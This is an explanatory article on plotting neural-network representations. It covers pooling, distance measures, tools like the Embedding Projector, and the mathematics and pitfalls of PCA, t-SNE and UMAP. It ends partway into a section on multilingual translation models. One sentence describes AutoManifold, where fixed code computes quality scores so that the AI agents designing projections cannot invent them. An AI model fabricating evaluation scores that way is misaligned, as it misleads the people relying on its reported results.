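# Visualizing the internal representations of neural networks to understand and debug them

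## What is a picture of a network's internal representations?

A picture of a neural network's internal representations is a scatter plot, in two or three dimensions, of numbers that the network computes between its input and its output. Each point usually stands for one input, such as a word, a sentence or a photograph, and two points should lie close together if the network computed similar numbers for their inputs. Researchers draw these plots to see what a network has learned in training and where it goes wrong.

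A neural network is a program that depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. The network works in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it using its own weights, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is the input's *representation* at that layer. Papers also call it an "activation vector", "latent state" or "embedding". Mathematicians call such a list a vector, and treat a vector of 2,000 numbers as a point in a space of 2,000 dimensions, much as a pair of numbers marks a point on a map. Nobody can look at 2,000 dimensions, so some procedure has to reduce them to two or three. The resulting layout is a *projection*.

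### From a sentence to a vector

Before a language model can process a sentence, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and altering language models, lay out what happens next in a transformer, the design behind most current models. The model holds a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It looks up the token's row, and older models add a second vector that encodes the token's place in the text. Each layer then makes two additions:

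$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the token's vector as it enters layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of the attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and $f^{l}$ is the output of the feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. The running total $x^{l}$ is the token's *hidden state*. The word "bank" starts from the same row in "river bank" and "savings bank", but after a few layers its hidden states differ because attention has added a different vector in each case.

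A sentence of six tokens therefore has six hidden states at every layer, and a plot with one point per sentence needs a single vector. Turning many into one is *pooling*. The commonest way is to take the mean, number by number, over the sentence's $T$ tokens:

$$\bar{x}^{l} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} x_i^{l}$$

*Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) runs literal sentences ("the dog is outside") and idioms ("bite the bullet") through two small models and averages the hidden states for each input at every layer. This gives 2,048 numbers per input at each layer in Llama-3.2-1B and 1,152 in Gemma-3-1B-PT.

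Token vectors can also be combined by max pooling, which keeps the largest value at each position, and some models reserve a special token whose vector stands for the whole sentence. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), which introduced a model built to produce sentence vectors, compared these two methods with the mean on a sentence-similarity benchmark. With one training objective, the mean scored 87.44, the special token 86.62 and max pooling 69.92. With another, all three scored within two points of each other. These models were trained with the pooling already in place, so the scores do not carry over to pooling the hidden states of a finished model, but they do show that how much the choice of method matters can vary.

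"Close" also needs a definition. *Euclidean distance* is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. *Cosine distance* is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it compares their directions and ignores their lengths:

$$d_{\text{Euc}}(a,b)=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}, \qquad d_{\cos}(a,b)=1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Let $a=(1,1)$, $b=(10,10)$ and $c=(1,0)$. The nearest neighbour of $a$ is $c$ by Euclidean distance (1, versus 12.7 for $b$), but $b$ by cosine distance (0, versus 0.29 for $c$).

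### Making the picture

To make a picture of a network's internal representations, you choose inputs and a layer, collect the vectors that layer produces, project them, colour the points by some label, and look at the result. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) describes each step in unusual detail for two older language models, GPT-2 and LLaMa, and shows how much the result depends on decisions along the way.

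They used passages from books published before 1919 as inputs, with 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 of 2,048 tokens for LLaMa. A plot can only show variation that is present in the inputs, so theirs cannot show how either model handles computer code, for example. They then recorded vectors at six places in every layer, including before and after each of the additions described above. LLaMa has 32 layers, so this produced roughly 25 million vectors from 192 places. That is too many to plot legibly, so a researcher has to choose which ones to show.

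The choice of layer greatly affects what a picture shows. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) includes plots of every layer of the model Qwen2-7B-Instruct as it processed the same school mathematics problems in different languages. The points cluster by language near the input and output, but the languages mix in the middle layers. Someone who plotted only an early or a middle layer would conclude that the model keeps languages apart or that it merges them, depending on the layer.

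The change can also be abrupt. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) planted an artificial signal at one of ten positions in a prompt and plotted the hidden states of the prompt's last token. In all three model families, the points for the ten positions largely overlapped at one layer and formed ten separate clusters at the next. But a grouping algorithm could recover the positions better than chance at the earlier layer, so some of the structure was there before it was visible in the plot.

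Ning and colleagues processed the vectors in several ways before projecting them. They often left out the first token of a passage because, in the middle layers, its vector is far longer than any other. A few vectors that long stretch the axes and squeeze the remaining points together. When comparing layers, they rescaled vectors to length one, since later layers produce longer vectors that would otherwise dominate. They also averaged vectors. Averaging over passages preserves the differences between positions in the text and reveals a wavy pattern in GPT-2, which disappears if the vectors are averaged over positions instead.

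Averaging over contexts can change which layer looks most interesting. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared the arrangement of word vectors inside models with the word similarities implied by the models' answers. The match was best about 30% of the way through the network for vectors taken from prompts that focused on the word, and about 72% of the way through for vectors averaged over many natural contexts.

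The next step is to project the vectors, usually with PCA, which is linear, or with t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep near neighbours together. UMAP was too slow for the full set, so Ning and colleagues fitted it to 100,000 random vectors and used it to plot a different 500,000. Because UMAP also involves chance, they ran it several times. Every run showed a clear separation between the outputs of attention steps and those of feed-forward steps. In some of the LLaMa runs, however, a few outliers squeezed all the other points into a corner.

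These projection methods do not normally use labels. The researcher adds them last, as colours, and the same cloud of points gives a different impression when coloured by language, topic or sentence length. A pattern may go unnoticed if nobody thinks to colour for it.

Looking at a picture yields a guess, which two other tools can help check. One is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the representations. If it succeeds, the representations contain information about that property. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), linear probes identified the language of a text with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct onward. In the middle layers of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, by contrast, languages looked mixed. The models differ, so the two results do not contradict each other, but languages that look mixed in a picture may still be easy to tell apart in the full space.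 The drawback of probes, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, is that one has to choose the property in advance. Pictures are appealing partly because they require no such choice until it is time to colour them.

An *intervention* changes a representation, or the model, to test whether the behaviour changes as predicted. One way to intervene uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands, each ideally matching one recognisable concept. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) increase the feature for cats, convert the result back into an ordinary representation and replace the original with it. The model's answer then shifts towards cats.

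### Neighbours, overall shape and directions

A static plot permits little inspection. In *Embedding Projector*, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016), most of them at Google Brain, describe a web application that allows more. They first informally interviewed engineers and researchers at Google about how they worked, or wished they could work, with embedding vectors. Three tasks came up repeatedly, and the tool supports each in a different way.

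Many people wanted to inspect the neighbours of a single point to check whether to trust the model. In the Projector, clicking a point lists its nearest neighbours with their distances and highlights them in the plot. The user can also isolate the neighbours and run a new projection on them, which often helps more than zooming in.

Several users wanted to see the global geometry, meaning the overall shape of the cloud of points and any large clusters. To show this, the Projector computes the first ten principal components and lets the user plot any two or three, or switch to t-SNE.

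The last task, finding meaningful directions, had no tool at all that Smilkov and colleagues knew of. Earlier work on word vectors had found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives something like a "female" direction. The Projector lets users build such a direction themselves. The user types two searches, the program finds the points whose labels match each one and computes the two centroids (average positions) $c_A$ and $c_B$. Their difference becomes an axis of the plot, and every other point $x$ lands at

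$$\frac{x\cdot(c_B-c_A)}{\|c_B-c_A\|}$$

*Open sourcing the Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, 2016) gives an example from 35,000 phrases common in emails. It plots the hundred phrases nearest to "See attachments." along an axis from "yeah" on the left to "yes" on the right, which is meant to capture casual versus formal tone. Any two groups of points have a difference vector, so the existence of this axis doesn't show that it captures tone. The positions of phrases that weren't used to define the axis are more informative.

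Later tools have mostly added scale and context. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) presents Apple's open-source tool, which draws up to four million points smoothly on a laptop and links the plot to charts of other information about the data. In its example of 196,630 wine reviews, selecting a country or price range in a chart immediately filters the plot. The tool also labels clusters automatically, but it finds them from the density of points in the two-dimensional layout, so they may not be clusters in the original space. Apple's documentation, *Command Line Utility*, advises users to store their vectors and coordinates because the default model may change, arithmetic varies between devices and UMAP involves randomness. AI agents can now also use the tool to query the data, change charts and take screenshots.

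Side-by-side comparison of two sets of vectors was a desired feature for the Projector in 2016, and Ren and colleagues still listed it as missing. *dtour* (2026) animates the comparison. Points move from one projection to the next, or from one model's layout to another's, while the user watches a chosen group. In a layout of 70,000 clothing images, a tight cluster of 96 short trousers dispersed when the settings changed, which showed that the projection method had produced it. *LatentFlow* (2026), made for networks that process molecules, tracks how the structure changes across layers and states of the model. In *AutoManifold* (2026), AI agents design the projection, while fixed code computes the quality scores so that the agents cannot invent them.

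Some recent maps plot a model's features instead of its inputs. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) maps 36,864 sparse-autoencoder features of the small model SmolLM2, from a coarse overview down to finer neighbourhoods. The map positions each feature by a short description that another language model wrote, so nearby features have similar descriptions, and their closeness reflects SmolLM2's own geometry only indirectly.

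### Understanding and debugging

The wavy pattern in GPT-2 is a small example of using a picture to understand a network. GPT-2 learns a vector for each position in a text, and nobody specifies what those vectors should look like. Ning and colleagues averaged hidden states over passages and middle layers, reduced them to six dimensions with PCA, and plotted all fifteen pairs of dimensions. The positions trace a helix, as two earlier investigators had reported. The researchers had no right answer to compare it with, so the discovery was the regularity itself. What the model does with that regularity is a separate question.

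Engineers can find faults in a network by comparing its representations with what they expect to see. Smilkov and colleagues imagine an engineer who has built vectors for songs in a recommendation system and looks up the neighbours of "Stairway to Heaven". The engineer would expect to find "Whole Lotta Love", by the same band, but not "Let It Go", from the Disney film *Frozen*. If "Let It Go" does turn up, there is probably a fault in the data or the training, and the engineer knows where to start looking.

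The engineer with the songs said what a wrong answer would be before looking at the plot, and that order matters. A tutorial for the same tool, TensorFlow's *Visualizing Data using the Embedding Projector in TensorBoard*, trains a tiny network to sort 25,000 film reviews into positive and negative, using 16 numbers to represent each word piece. In the resulting plot, "Hitchcock" lies nearer to "nightmare" and "Anderson" nearer to "heart", which the tutorial attributes to Hitchcock's suspense and Wes Anderson's warmth. That may be right, but the explanation came after the neighbours were known, and someone could probably have explained a different pair of words too.

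## How do PCA, t-SNE and UMAP reduce hundreds of dimensions to two?

Whether "Hitchcock" appears next to "nightmare" in a plot depends on the projection method as well as on the network. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, but in a plane only three can. A two-dimensional plot of high-dimensional data therefore can't preserve every distance, and PCA, t-SNE and UMAP distort different ones.

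Three points can show much of the difference: A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 3). The squared distance is 1 from A to B, 9 from A to C and 10 from B to C.

### PCA

In their 2025 review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues trace PCA to the early twentieth century. The oldest PCA scatter plot they could find is from 1960 and shows measurements of 48 turtle shells.

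The method starts by subtracting the average vector $\bar{x}$ from every representation, which centres the cloud of points on zero. It then finds the direction along which the centred points vary most. If $u$ is a vector of length one, the position of point $x_i$ along it is $u\cdot(x_i-\bar{x})$, and the first principal component is

$$u_1=\arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u\cdot(x_i-\bar{x})\big)^2$$

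The second component $u_2$ solves the same problem among directions perpendicular to $u_1$, the third among directions perpendicular to both, and so on. In practice nobody searches for them one by one. The program computes the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together, and the components are its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The stretching factor $\lambda_k$ (the eigenvalue) equals the variance along component $k$. A two-dimensional plot puts $x_i$ at $\big(u_1\cdot(x_i-\bar{x}),\ u_2\cdot(x_i-\bar{x})\big)$, and the share of the variance it shows is

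$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_D}$$

where $D$ is the original number of dimensions.

When PCA reduces A, B and C from the plane to a line, it projects them onto the direction of greatest variance, which is nearly vertical and holds 93% of the variance. This puts A at −0.92, B at −1.10 and C at 2.03. Because the line nearly follows the large difference between A and C, the distance between them hardly changes, from 3 to 2.95, but the smaller distance from A to B falls from 1 to 0.18.

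A PCA projection can shrink distances but never stretch them, so two points that lie far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the original space. Points can still overlap in the plot even if they differ greatly in a direction it leaves out. In a plot of human genotypes by de Bodt and colleagues, one group overlaps others along the first two components and separates from them along the third. It helps to look at further pairs of components, as Ning and colleagues did with GPT-2's helix.

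### t-SNE: from distances to probabilities

t-SNE, short for "t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding", comes from van der Maaten and Hinton's *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). They often had data with thousands of dimensions, and used PCA to cut them to 30 before starting. t-SNE itself then replaces distances with probabilities. For each point $i$ it computes how likely $i$ would be to pick $j$ as its neighbour, if the chance fell off with distance along a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on $i$:

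$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\big(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

The scale $\sigma_i$ is the width of the bell curve around point $i$. With a scale of 1 around A, B gets the weight $e^{-1/2}=0.607$ and C gets $e^{-9/2}=0.011$. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.618, gives B 98.2% of A's neighbour probability and C 1.8%. C is three times as far from A as B is, but gets about 1/55 of B's probability.

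Only the difference between the squared distances affects this split. If both grew by 100, to 101 and 109, the split would still be 98 to 2, even though C would be only 4% farther from A than B is. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that t-SNE can draw clear clusters from data that hardly have any.

The scale matters a great deal, and the right one varies from place to place, because a width that takes in thirty neighbours in a dense region may take in none in a sparse one. So the user does not set $\sigma_i$ directly. The user sets the *perplexity*, which is defined as

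$$\text{Perp}_i=2^{H_i},\qquad H_i=-\sum_{j\neq i}p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

$H_i$ is the entropy of point $i$'s probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If $k$ neighbours share the probability equally, the perplexity is $k$, so perplexity works as a smooth count of neighbours. With a scale of 1, A's perplexity is 1.09, because B has almost all the probability. With a scale of 3, B's share falls to 61%, C's rises to 39%, and the perplexity is 1.95. For each point, the program searches for the $\sigma_i$ that produces the chosen perplexity.

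Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values for perplexity, and most current programs use 30. Because every point has the same perplexity, a point in a sparse region gets a wide bell curve and a point in a dense region gets a narrow one. This step removes most of the information about density. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson ran t-SNE on two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the two came out at about the same size.

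The exact shape of the bell curve matters less than one might expect. In *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020) replaced the Gaussian probabilities with equal weights for each point's 15 nearest neighbours. Their picture of MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, was almost identical. So the information t-SNE uses from the original space is mostly which points are near each other.

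The probabilities are lopsided so far. A gives C only 1.8%, but C has no close neighbours, and since its probabilities must also add up to one, it gives A 62% (again with scale 1). t-SNE averages the two views and divides by the number of points $n$:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

This gives 0.329 for the pair AB, 0.107 for AC and 0.065 for BC. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, so the total is 1. Averaging also ensures that an outlier like C has some influence on the layout. Without it, an outlier's probabilities could all be so small that its position would be almost arbitrary.

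### t-SNE: arranging the points

In the picture, t-SNE measures the similarity of two points at positions $y_i$ and $y_j$ with a different curve, the Student t distribution with one degree of freedom:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{Z},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2},\qquad Z=\sum_{k\neq l}w_{kl}$$

The best layout is the one whose $q_{ij}$ come closest to the $p_{ij}$. As the measure of mismatch, t-SNE uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions:

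$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This measure penalizes separating neighbours much more than placing distant points close together. If two neighbours with $p=0.1$ end up far apart in the picture, with $q=0.01$, the pair adds 0.23 to the sum. If two distant points with $p=0.01$ end up close together, with $q=0.1$, the pair adds −0.023. The second error is still penalized indirectly, because the $q_{ij}$ add up to 1 and giving this pair too much probability leaves less for others. t-SNE therefore puts much more weight on keeping neighbours together than on reproducing large distances.

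No formula gives the best layout directly. The program starts from some arrangement and improves it by gradient descent, moving every point a little in the direction that reduces the mismatch fastest, usually several hundred times or more. The gradient for point $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial y_i}=4\sum_{j}(p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,\frac{y_i-y_j}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2}$$

Van der Maaten and Hinton compare the t-SNE gradient to the forces from a set of springs. The spring between two points pulls them together if $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$, which means they are too far apart in the picture, and pushes them apart if it is smaller. In the original method, all points start in a tiny random clump near the centre, so the distances between A, B and C are all close to zero and every $q_{ij}$ is about 1/6, or 0.167. The pair AB has $p=0.329$, so A and B attract each other. AC and BC, at 0.107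 and 0.065, are below 0.167, so C starts moving away from both at the first step.

With thousands of points the descent can get stuck, because a cluster that forms on the wrong side of the picture may have to pass through others to reach its neighbours. *Early exaggeration* reduces this problem by multiplying every $p_{ij}$ by a constant for the first steps, which strengthens all the attractions. Neighbours then gather into tight clumps with empty space between them, so whole clumps can move past one another. Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied by 4 for 50 steps. Current programs multiply by 12 for 250 steps by default.

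### Why the tails are heavy

An earlier method, SNE, used Gaussians in the picture as well as in the original space, and its points tended to crowd together in the middle of the picture. This happens because a plane has too little room. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only 4. A point in ten dimensions can have a few near neighbours and an enormous number of moderately distant ones, which can't all fit at the right distance on a plane, so some end up too far away. SNE pulls each of these too-distant pairs together with a very small force, but there are so many pairs that the combined force crushes the points into the centre and closes the gaps between clusters.

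The t distribution removes most of that pull because it has heavy tails, meaning it falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian at large distances. A pair of points therefore has to move much farther apart to match a small probability.

The t distribution places distant points farther away in the picture, and A's probabilities show by how much. Suppose B is at distance 1 from A in the picture, and the ratio of C's probability to B's must stay at $e^{-4}$, or 0.018. A Gaussian of scale 1 would place C at its original distance of 3. With the t distribution, B's similarity is $1/(1+1)=0.5$, so C's must be $0.5\times0.018=0.0092$, and solving $1/(1+d^2)=0.0092$ gives a distance of 10.4. By the same calculation, a point at distance 2 would move to 2.8, and one at distance 4 to 60. Near neighbours stay roughly where they were, and points beyond them can move much farther away without penalty.

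These figures account only for A's probabilities. In the three-point data set, C's probability for A is high because A is its nearest point, and this pulls C back towards A. In a real data set, C would usually have closer neighbours, so its probability for A would also be tiny and the two points would drift apart. This drift lets t-SNE make room for visible gaps between clusters, but it also makes the width of a gap a poor guide to the original distance.

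### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive UMAP from topology, but the algorithm can be understood without the theory. It builds a graph of neighbouring points and then draws the graph in two dimensions.

For each point $i$, the program finds the $k$ nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and notes the distance $r_i$ to the closest one. It connects $i$ to each neighbour $j$ with the weight

$$a_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\ d(x_i,x_j)-r_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

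and chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the weights add up to $\log_2 k$, about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. The number $k$ plays much the same part as perplexity in t-SNE. A small value brings out fine detail and a large one the broad shape. The subtraction of $r_i$ means that a point's closest neighbour always gets the full weight of 1, however far away it is.

UMAP combines the weights in the two directions of a connection as $v_{ij}=a_{ij}+a_{ji}-a_{ij}a_{ji}$. With the scale set to 1 by hand, the weight from A to C is $e^{-2}=0.14$. The weight from C to A is 1 because A is C's closest neighbour, so the combined weight is $0.14+1-0.14=1$. The outlier C is therefore connected to A as strongly as B is in UMAP's graph, whereas in t-SNE the value for AC was about a third of the value for AB.

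The drawing stage compares each weight $v_{ij}$ with a similarity $w_{ij}$ in the picture. The curve for $w_{ij}$ is close to the one in t-SNE. Its exact shape depends on a setting called the minimum distance, which controls how tightly points may pack, and which McInnes and colleagues regard as essentially aesthetic. The quantity to minimise is a cross-entropy, which comes to the following once the parts that do not depend on the layout are left out:

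$$-\sum_{i\neq j}\big[v_{ij}\log w_{ij}+(1-v_{ij})\log(1-w_{ij})\big]$$

The first term pulls connected points together and the second pushes unconnected points apart. t-SNE has to divide by $Z$, a sum over all pairs, but UMAP can compute each pair's term separately, so the program can work through the connections one at a time. After pulling a connected pair together, it picks a few other points at random, five by default, and pushes one of the pair away from them. This shortcut, called *negative sampling*, saves a great deal of computing by skipping all the other pushes, but it also changes the picture.

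### Attraction and repulsion

Böhm and colleagues put t-SNE and UMAP into a common form by separating the pulls from the pushes. In t-SNE, with $v_{ij}=n\,p_{ij}$, the gradient is proportional to

$$\underbrace{\sum_j v_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i-y_j)}_{\text{attraction}}\;-\;\underbrace{\frac{n}{\rho Z}\sum_j w_{ij}^2(y_i-y_j)}_{\text{repulsion}}$$

Standard t-SNE has $\rho=1$. A larger $\rho$ weakens the repulsion, which amounts to keeping the exaggeration switched on for the whole run.

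On the MNIST digits, standard t-SNE produced ten clusters with little white space between them. At $\rho=4$ the clusters shrank, the white space grew, and digits of similar shape moved together, with 4, 7 and 9 in one group and 3, 5 and 8 in another. At $\rho=30$ all the clusters joined up. UMAP's picture closely resembled the one at $\rho=4$, both on MNIST and on the other data sets tested.

UMAP's formula does not predict this, since it specifies stronger repulsion than t-SNE's. Böhm and colleagues traced the difference to negative sampling, in which UMAP computes only a random sample of the pushes between points. With 70,000 points and 15 neighbours each, a full calculation would apply roughly 4,700 pushes for every pull, but UMAP applies five. When they raised this number from 5 to 500 and then to 2,000 on a sample of 6,000 digits, the picture expanded and the white space shrank. When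 they weakened each push in proportion, so that the total stayed the same, the layout did not change. They also wrote a version of UMAP that computes every push. At the official repulsion strength, its output looked nothing like a normal UMAP picture, and they had to cut the repulsion to a ten-thousandth to recover the usual one. The compact, well-separated clusters in UMAP plots are thus largely a side effect of a computing shortcut, and the white space around them doesn't measure anything in the data.

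Stronger attraction can help reveal gradual change, though. Böhm and colleagues generated twenty clusters in 50 dimensions, evenly spaced along a line, and started every layout from random positions without early exaggeration. Standard t-SNE separated the twenty clusters but completely lost their order. At $\rho=30$, it recovered the line, but the clusters almost vanished. A standard t-SNE plot could therefore easily hide gradual changes in a model's representations, such as those that follow a word's position in a text.

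Raising $\rho$ makes t-SNE less accurate locally. With standard t-SNE on MNIST, 34% of a point's 15 nearest neighbours in the original space, on average, were still among its 15 nearest in the picture. The share fell to 12% at $\rho=4$ and 6% at $\rho=30$. UMAP scored about the same as t-SNE at $\rho=4$.

### Where the points start

Gradient descent improves a layout in small steps, so the starting positions can determine the overall shape of the result. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, showed this with a simple example, 7,000 points sampled from a slightly noisy circle. From random starting positions, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP a tangled web with several tears. Nearly every point had the right neighbours, but no force acted over a long enough range to untie the knot. Both methods drew a circle when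 t-SNE started from a PCA layout and UMAP from a spectral layout, which comes from the eigenvectors of the neighbour graph.

In a benchmark on cell data, UMAP had scored higher than t-SNE for preserving overall structure, but the benchmark used each program's defaults, so t-SNE had a random start and UMAP a spectral one. Kobak and Linderman repeated the benchmark with both kinds of start and measured the correlation between distances in the original space and distances in the picture.

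| | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random start | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| t-SNE, PCA start | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| UMAP, random start | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| UMAP, spectral start | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

The points' starting positions mattered much more than the choice between t-SNE and UMAP. UMAP's apparent advantage came from its default starting positions, although people still often say that UMAP keeps global structure and t-SNE does not.

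A higher perplexity can also improve the overall layout, but it loses some local detail. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, tested both a higher perplexity and a PCA start on 15,500 artificial points of fifteen types, which formed three larger classes. With perplexity 30 and a random start, t-SNE separated the types well but scattered them without regard to class. Raising the perplexity to 155 drew related types together but preserved fewer near neighbours. Starting from PCA improved the arrangement of the types without changing the share of near neighbours preserved. It also makes the picture repeatable, because the starting positions are no longer random. A PCA start has almost no downside, and openTSNE, a widely used t-SNE program, uses it by default.

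PCA produces a formula that a researcher can apply to a new sentence's representation to add it to an old plot. t-SNE, however it is initialized, produces positions only for the points it was given. As a workaround, Kobak and Berens suggest finding the new point's ten nearest neighbours in the original space and placing it at the median of their positions in the plot. This works only if the old data contain something similar, but it would still give a new kind of input a position in the plot.

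### The methods on the same data

De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four data sets. The one most like the data in a language-model plot consists of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into a vector of 768 numbers. The methods included PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and *multidimensional scaling* (MDS), which moves points until both large and small distances in the picture match the original distances as closely as possible.

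The t-SNE and UMAP pictures showed clusters with recognisable topics, such as video games or mathematics. UMAP separated the large topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out smaller ones, including individual countries within a region about countries. The colours in the figure come from an algorithm that searched for clusters in the UMAP picture itself, so they make UMAP look especially tidy but aren't evidence in its favour. PCA and MDS produced fuzzy clouds with no useful structure.

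PCA failed largely because its first two components held only 6.6% of the variance. That is about 25 times what two directions would hold if the variance were spread evenly over all 768, but it leaves out more than 93%. MDS failed because most pairs of points in high-dimensional data tend to be about equally far apart, and a plane cannot accurately show hundreds of thousands of points at nearly equal distances.

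De Bodt and colleagues scored the pictures by counting how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the original space were still among its ten nearest in the picture. On the Wikipedia data, t-SNE kept 26%, UMAP kept 8%, and PCA and MDS kept practically none. Chance would give about 0.002%, so 26% is a good result for two dimensions, but even t-SNE placed roughly three in four of a paragraph's closest neighbours outside its immediate surroundings. Finding a point's neighbours reliably therefore requires computing them in the original space.

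The other main score was the correlation between distances in the original data and distances in the picture. MDS reached 0.63, PCA 0.32, t-SNE 0.27 and UMAP 0.23. The other three data sets were two collections of cells and one of human genotypes. On all four data sets, t-SNE kept the most near neighbours, and PCA and MDS had the highest distance correlations. The scores for the two cell collections compare the picture with data that PCA had already reduced to 50 dimensions, so they do not include whatever that step lost.

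PCA's lead on overall distances depends on the measure used. De Bodt and colleagues also computed how much the ratio between picture distance and original distance varies from pair to pair, where lower is better. MDS was still best on all four data sets, but t-SNE beat PCA on every one, scoring 0.22 against PCA's 0.28 on Wikipedia. This can happen when PCA preserves some distances much better than others, as it did with A, B and C. It kept 98% of the distance from A to C but only 18% of the distance from A to B, so its ratios were very uneven even though the large distances came out well. That unevenness has little effect on a correlation, because the large distances dominate it.

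The share of variance is an imperfect score too. In the genotype data, the first two components held only 5.8% of the variance, even less than for Wikipedia, yet PCA's distance correlation was 0.83. This is probably because the remaining variance was spread thinly over thousands of directions and added about the same amount to every distance. A low percentage on the axes means that a PCA plot leaves out much of the variance, but readers need a second measure to find out whether the missing part matters.

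In the table below, the last two columns give the Wikipedia scores from de Bodt and colleagues.

| Method | What it tries to keep | What it gives up | Ten nearest neighbours kept | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | The directions in which the data vary most | All differences along other directions, which often include those between near neighbours | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| MDS | All distances, large and small | Near neighbours, when most distances are similar | 0.00 | 0.63 |
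| t-SNE | Each point's nearest neighbours | Density, cluster size, the distances between clusters, and a formula for placing new points | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| UMAP | Connections in a graph of nearest neighbours | Density and the distances between clusters, as in t-SNE, and more of the exact neighbours | 0.08 | 0.23 |

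## Do pictures show that a translation model represents all languages alike?

A t-SNE plot is most reliable for showing which points are neighbours. In 2016, researchers at Google used one to study a network that translates between several languages. They concluded that it computes similar numbers for sentences with the same meaning, and saw signs of an *interlingua*, a representation of a sentence's meaning that isn't specific to any language. Studies of larger models have since reported both that the representations of different languages merge inside a network and that they stay separate at every layer. Both can be true of the same model because the methods measure different things.

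### Encoder, decoder and attention

Neural translation systems of that time had two main parts. The *encoder* reads the source sentence and produces a vector, or state, for each word piece. The *decoder* writes the translation one piece at a time. Before each new piece, an *attention* step gives every encoder state a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and sums the weighted states:

$$c_t=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{t,i}\,h_i$$

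Here $h_i$ is the encoder state for source piece $i$, $\alpha_{t,i}$ is its weight at step $t$, and $c_t$ is the *context vector*. A system translating "red car" into Spanish might give "car" a weight of 0.9 and "red" a weight of 0.1 just before writing "coche", so the context vector would be close to the state for "car". For the next word, "rojo", most of the weight would move to "red". Each step has its own context vector, so a translation of 20 pieces has 20 of them.

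Translation models usually handled a single language pair. Google supported more than 100 languages, and would have needed over 200 models just to translate to and from English. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained one model on many pairs at once. They changed only the data, adding an artificial token to the start of each source sentence to name the target language. Changing the token from "to Spanish" to "to Japanese" makes the model translate the same English sentence into Japanese instead. The model has to work out the source language from the text.

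With this design, a user can request a pair of languages that never occurred together in training, which is *zero-shot translation*. To see how well it worked, Johnson and colleagues used BLEU, a standard score that compares a system's output with a human translation. For runs of one, two, three and four words, BLEU computes the share $p_n$ of the output's runs that also occur in the human translation, and takes the geometric mean:

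$$\text{BLEU}=100\cdot B\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The factor $B$ lowers the score if the output is too short, and is 1 otherwise. Suppose the human translation is "the cat sat on a mat" and the system writes "the cat sat on the mat". The output matches 5 of 6 words (the second "the" doesn't count), 3 of 5 pairs, 2 of 4 triples and 1 of 3 runs of four. BLEU is 54, although only one word differs. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, and it is most useful for comparing systems on the same test set.

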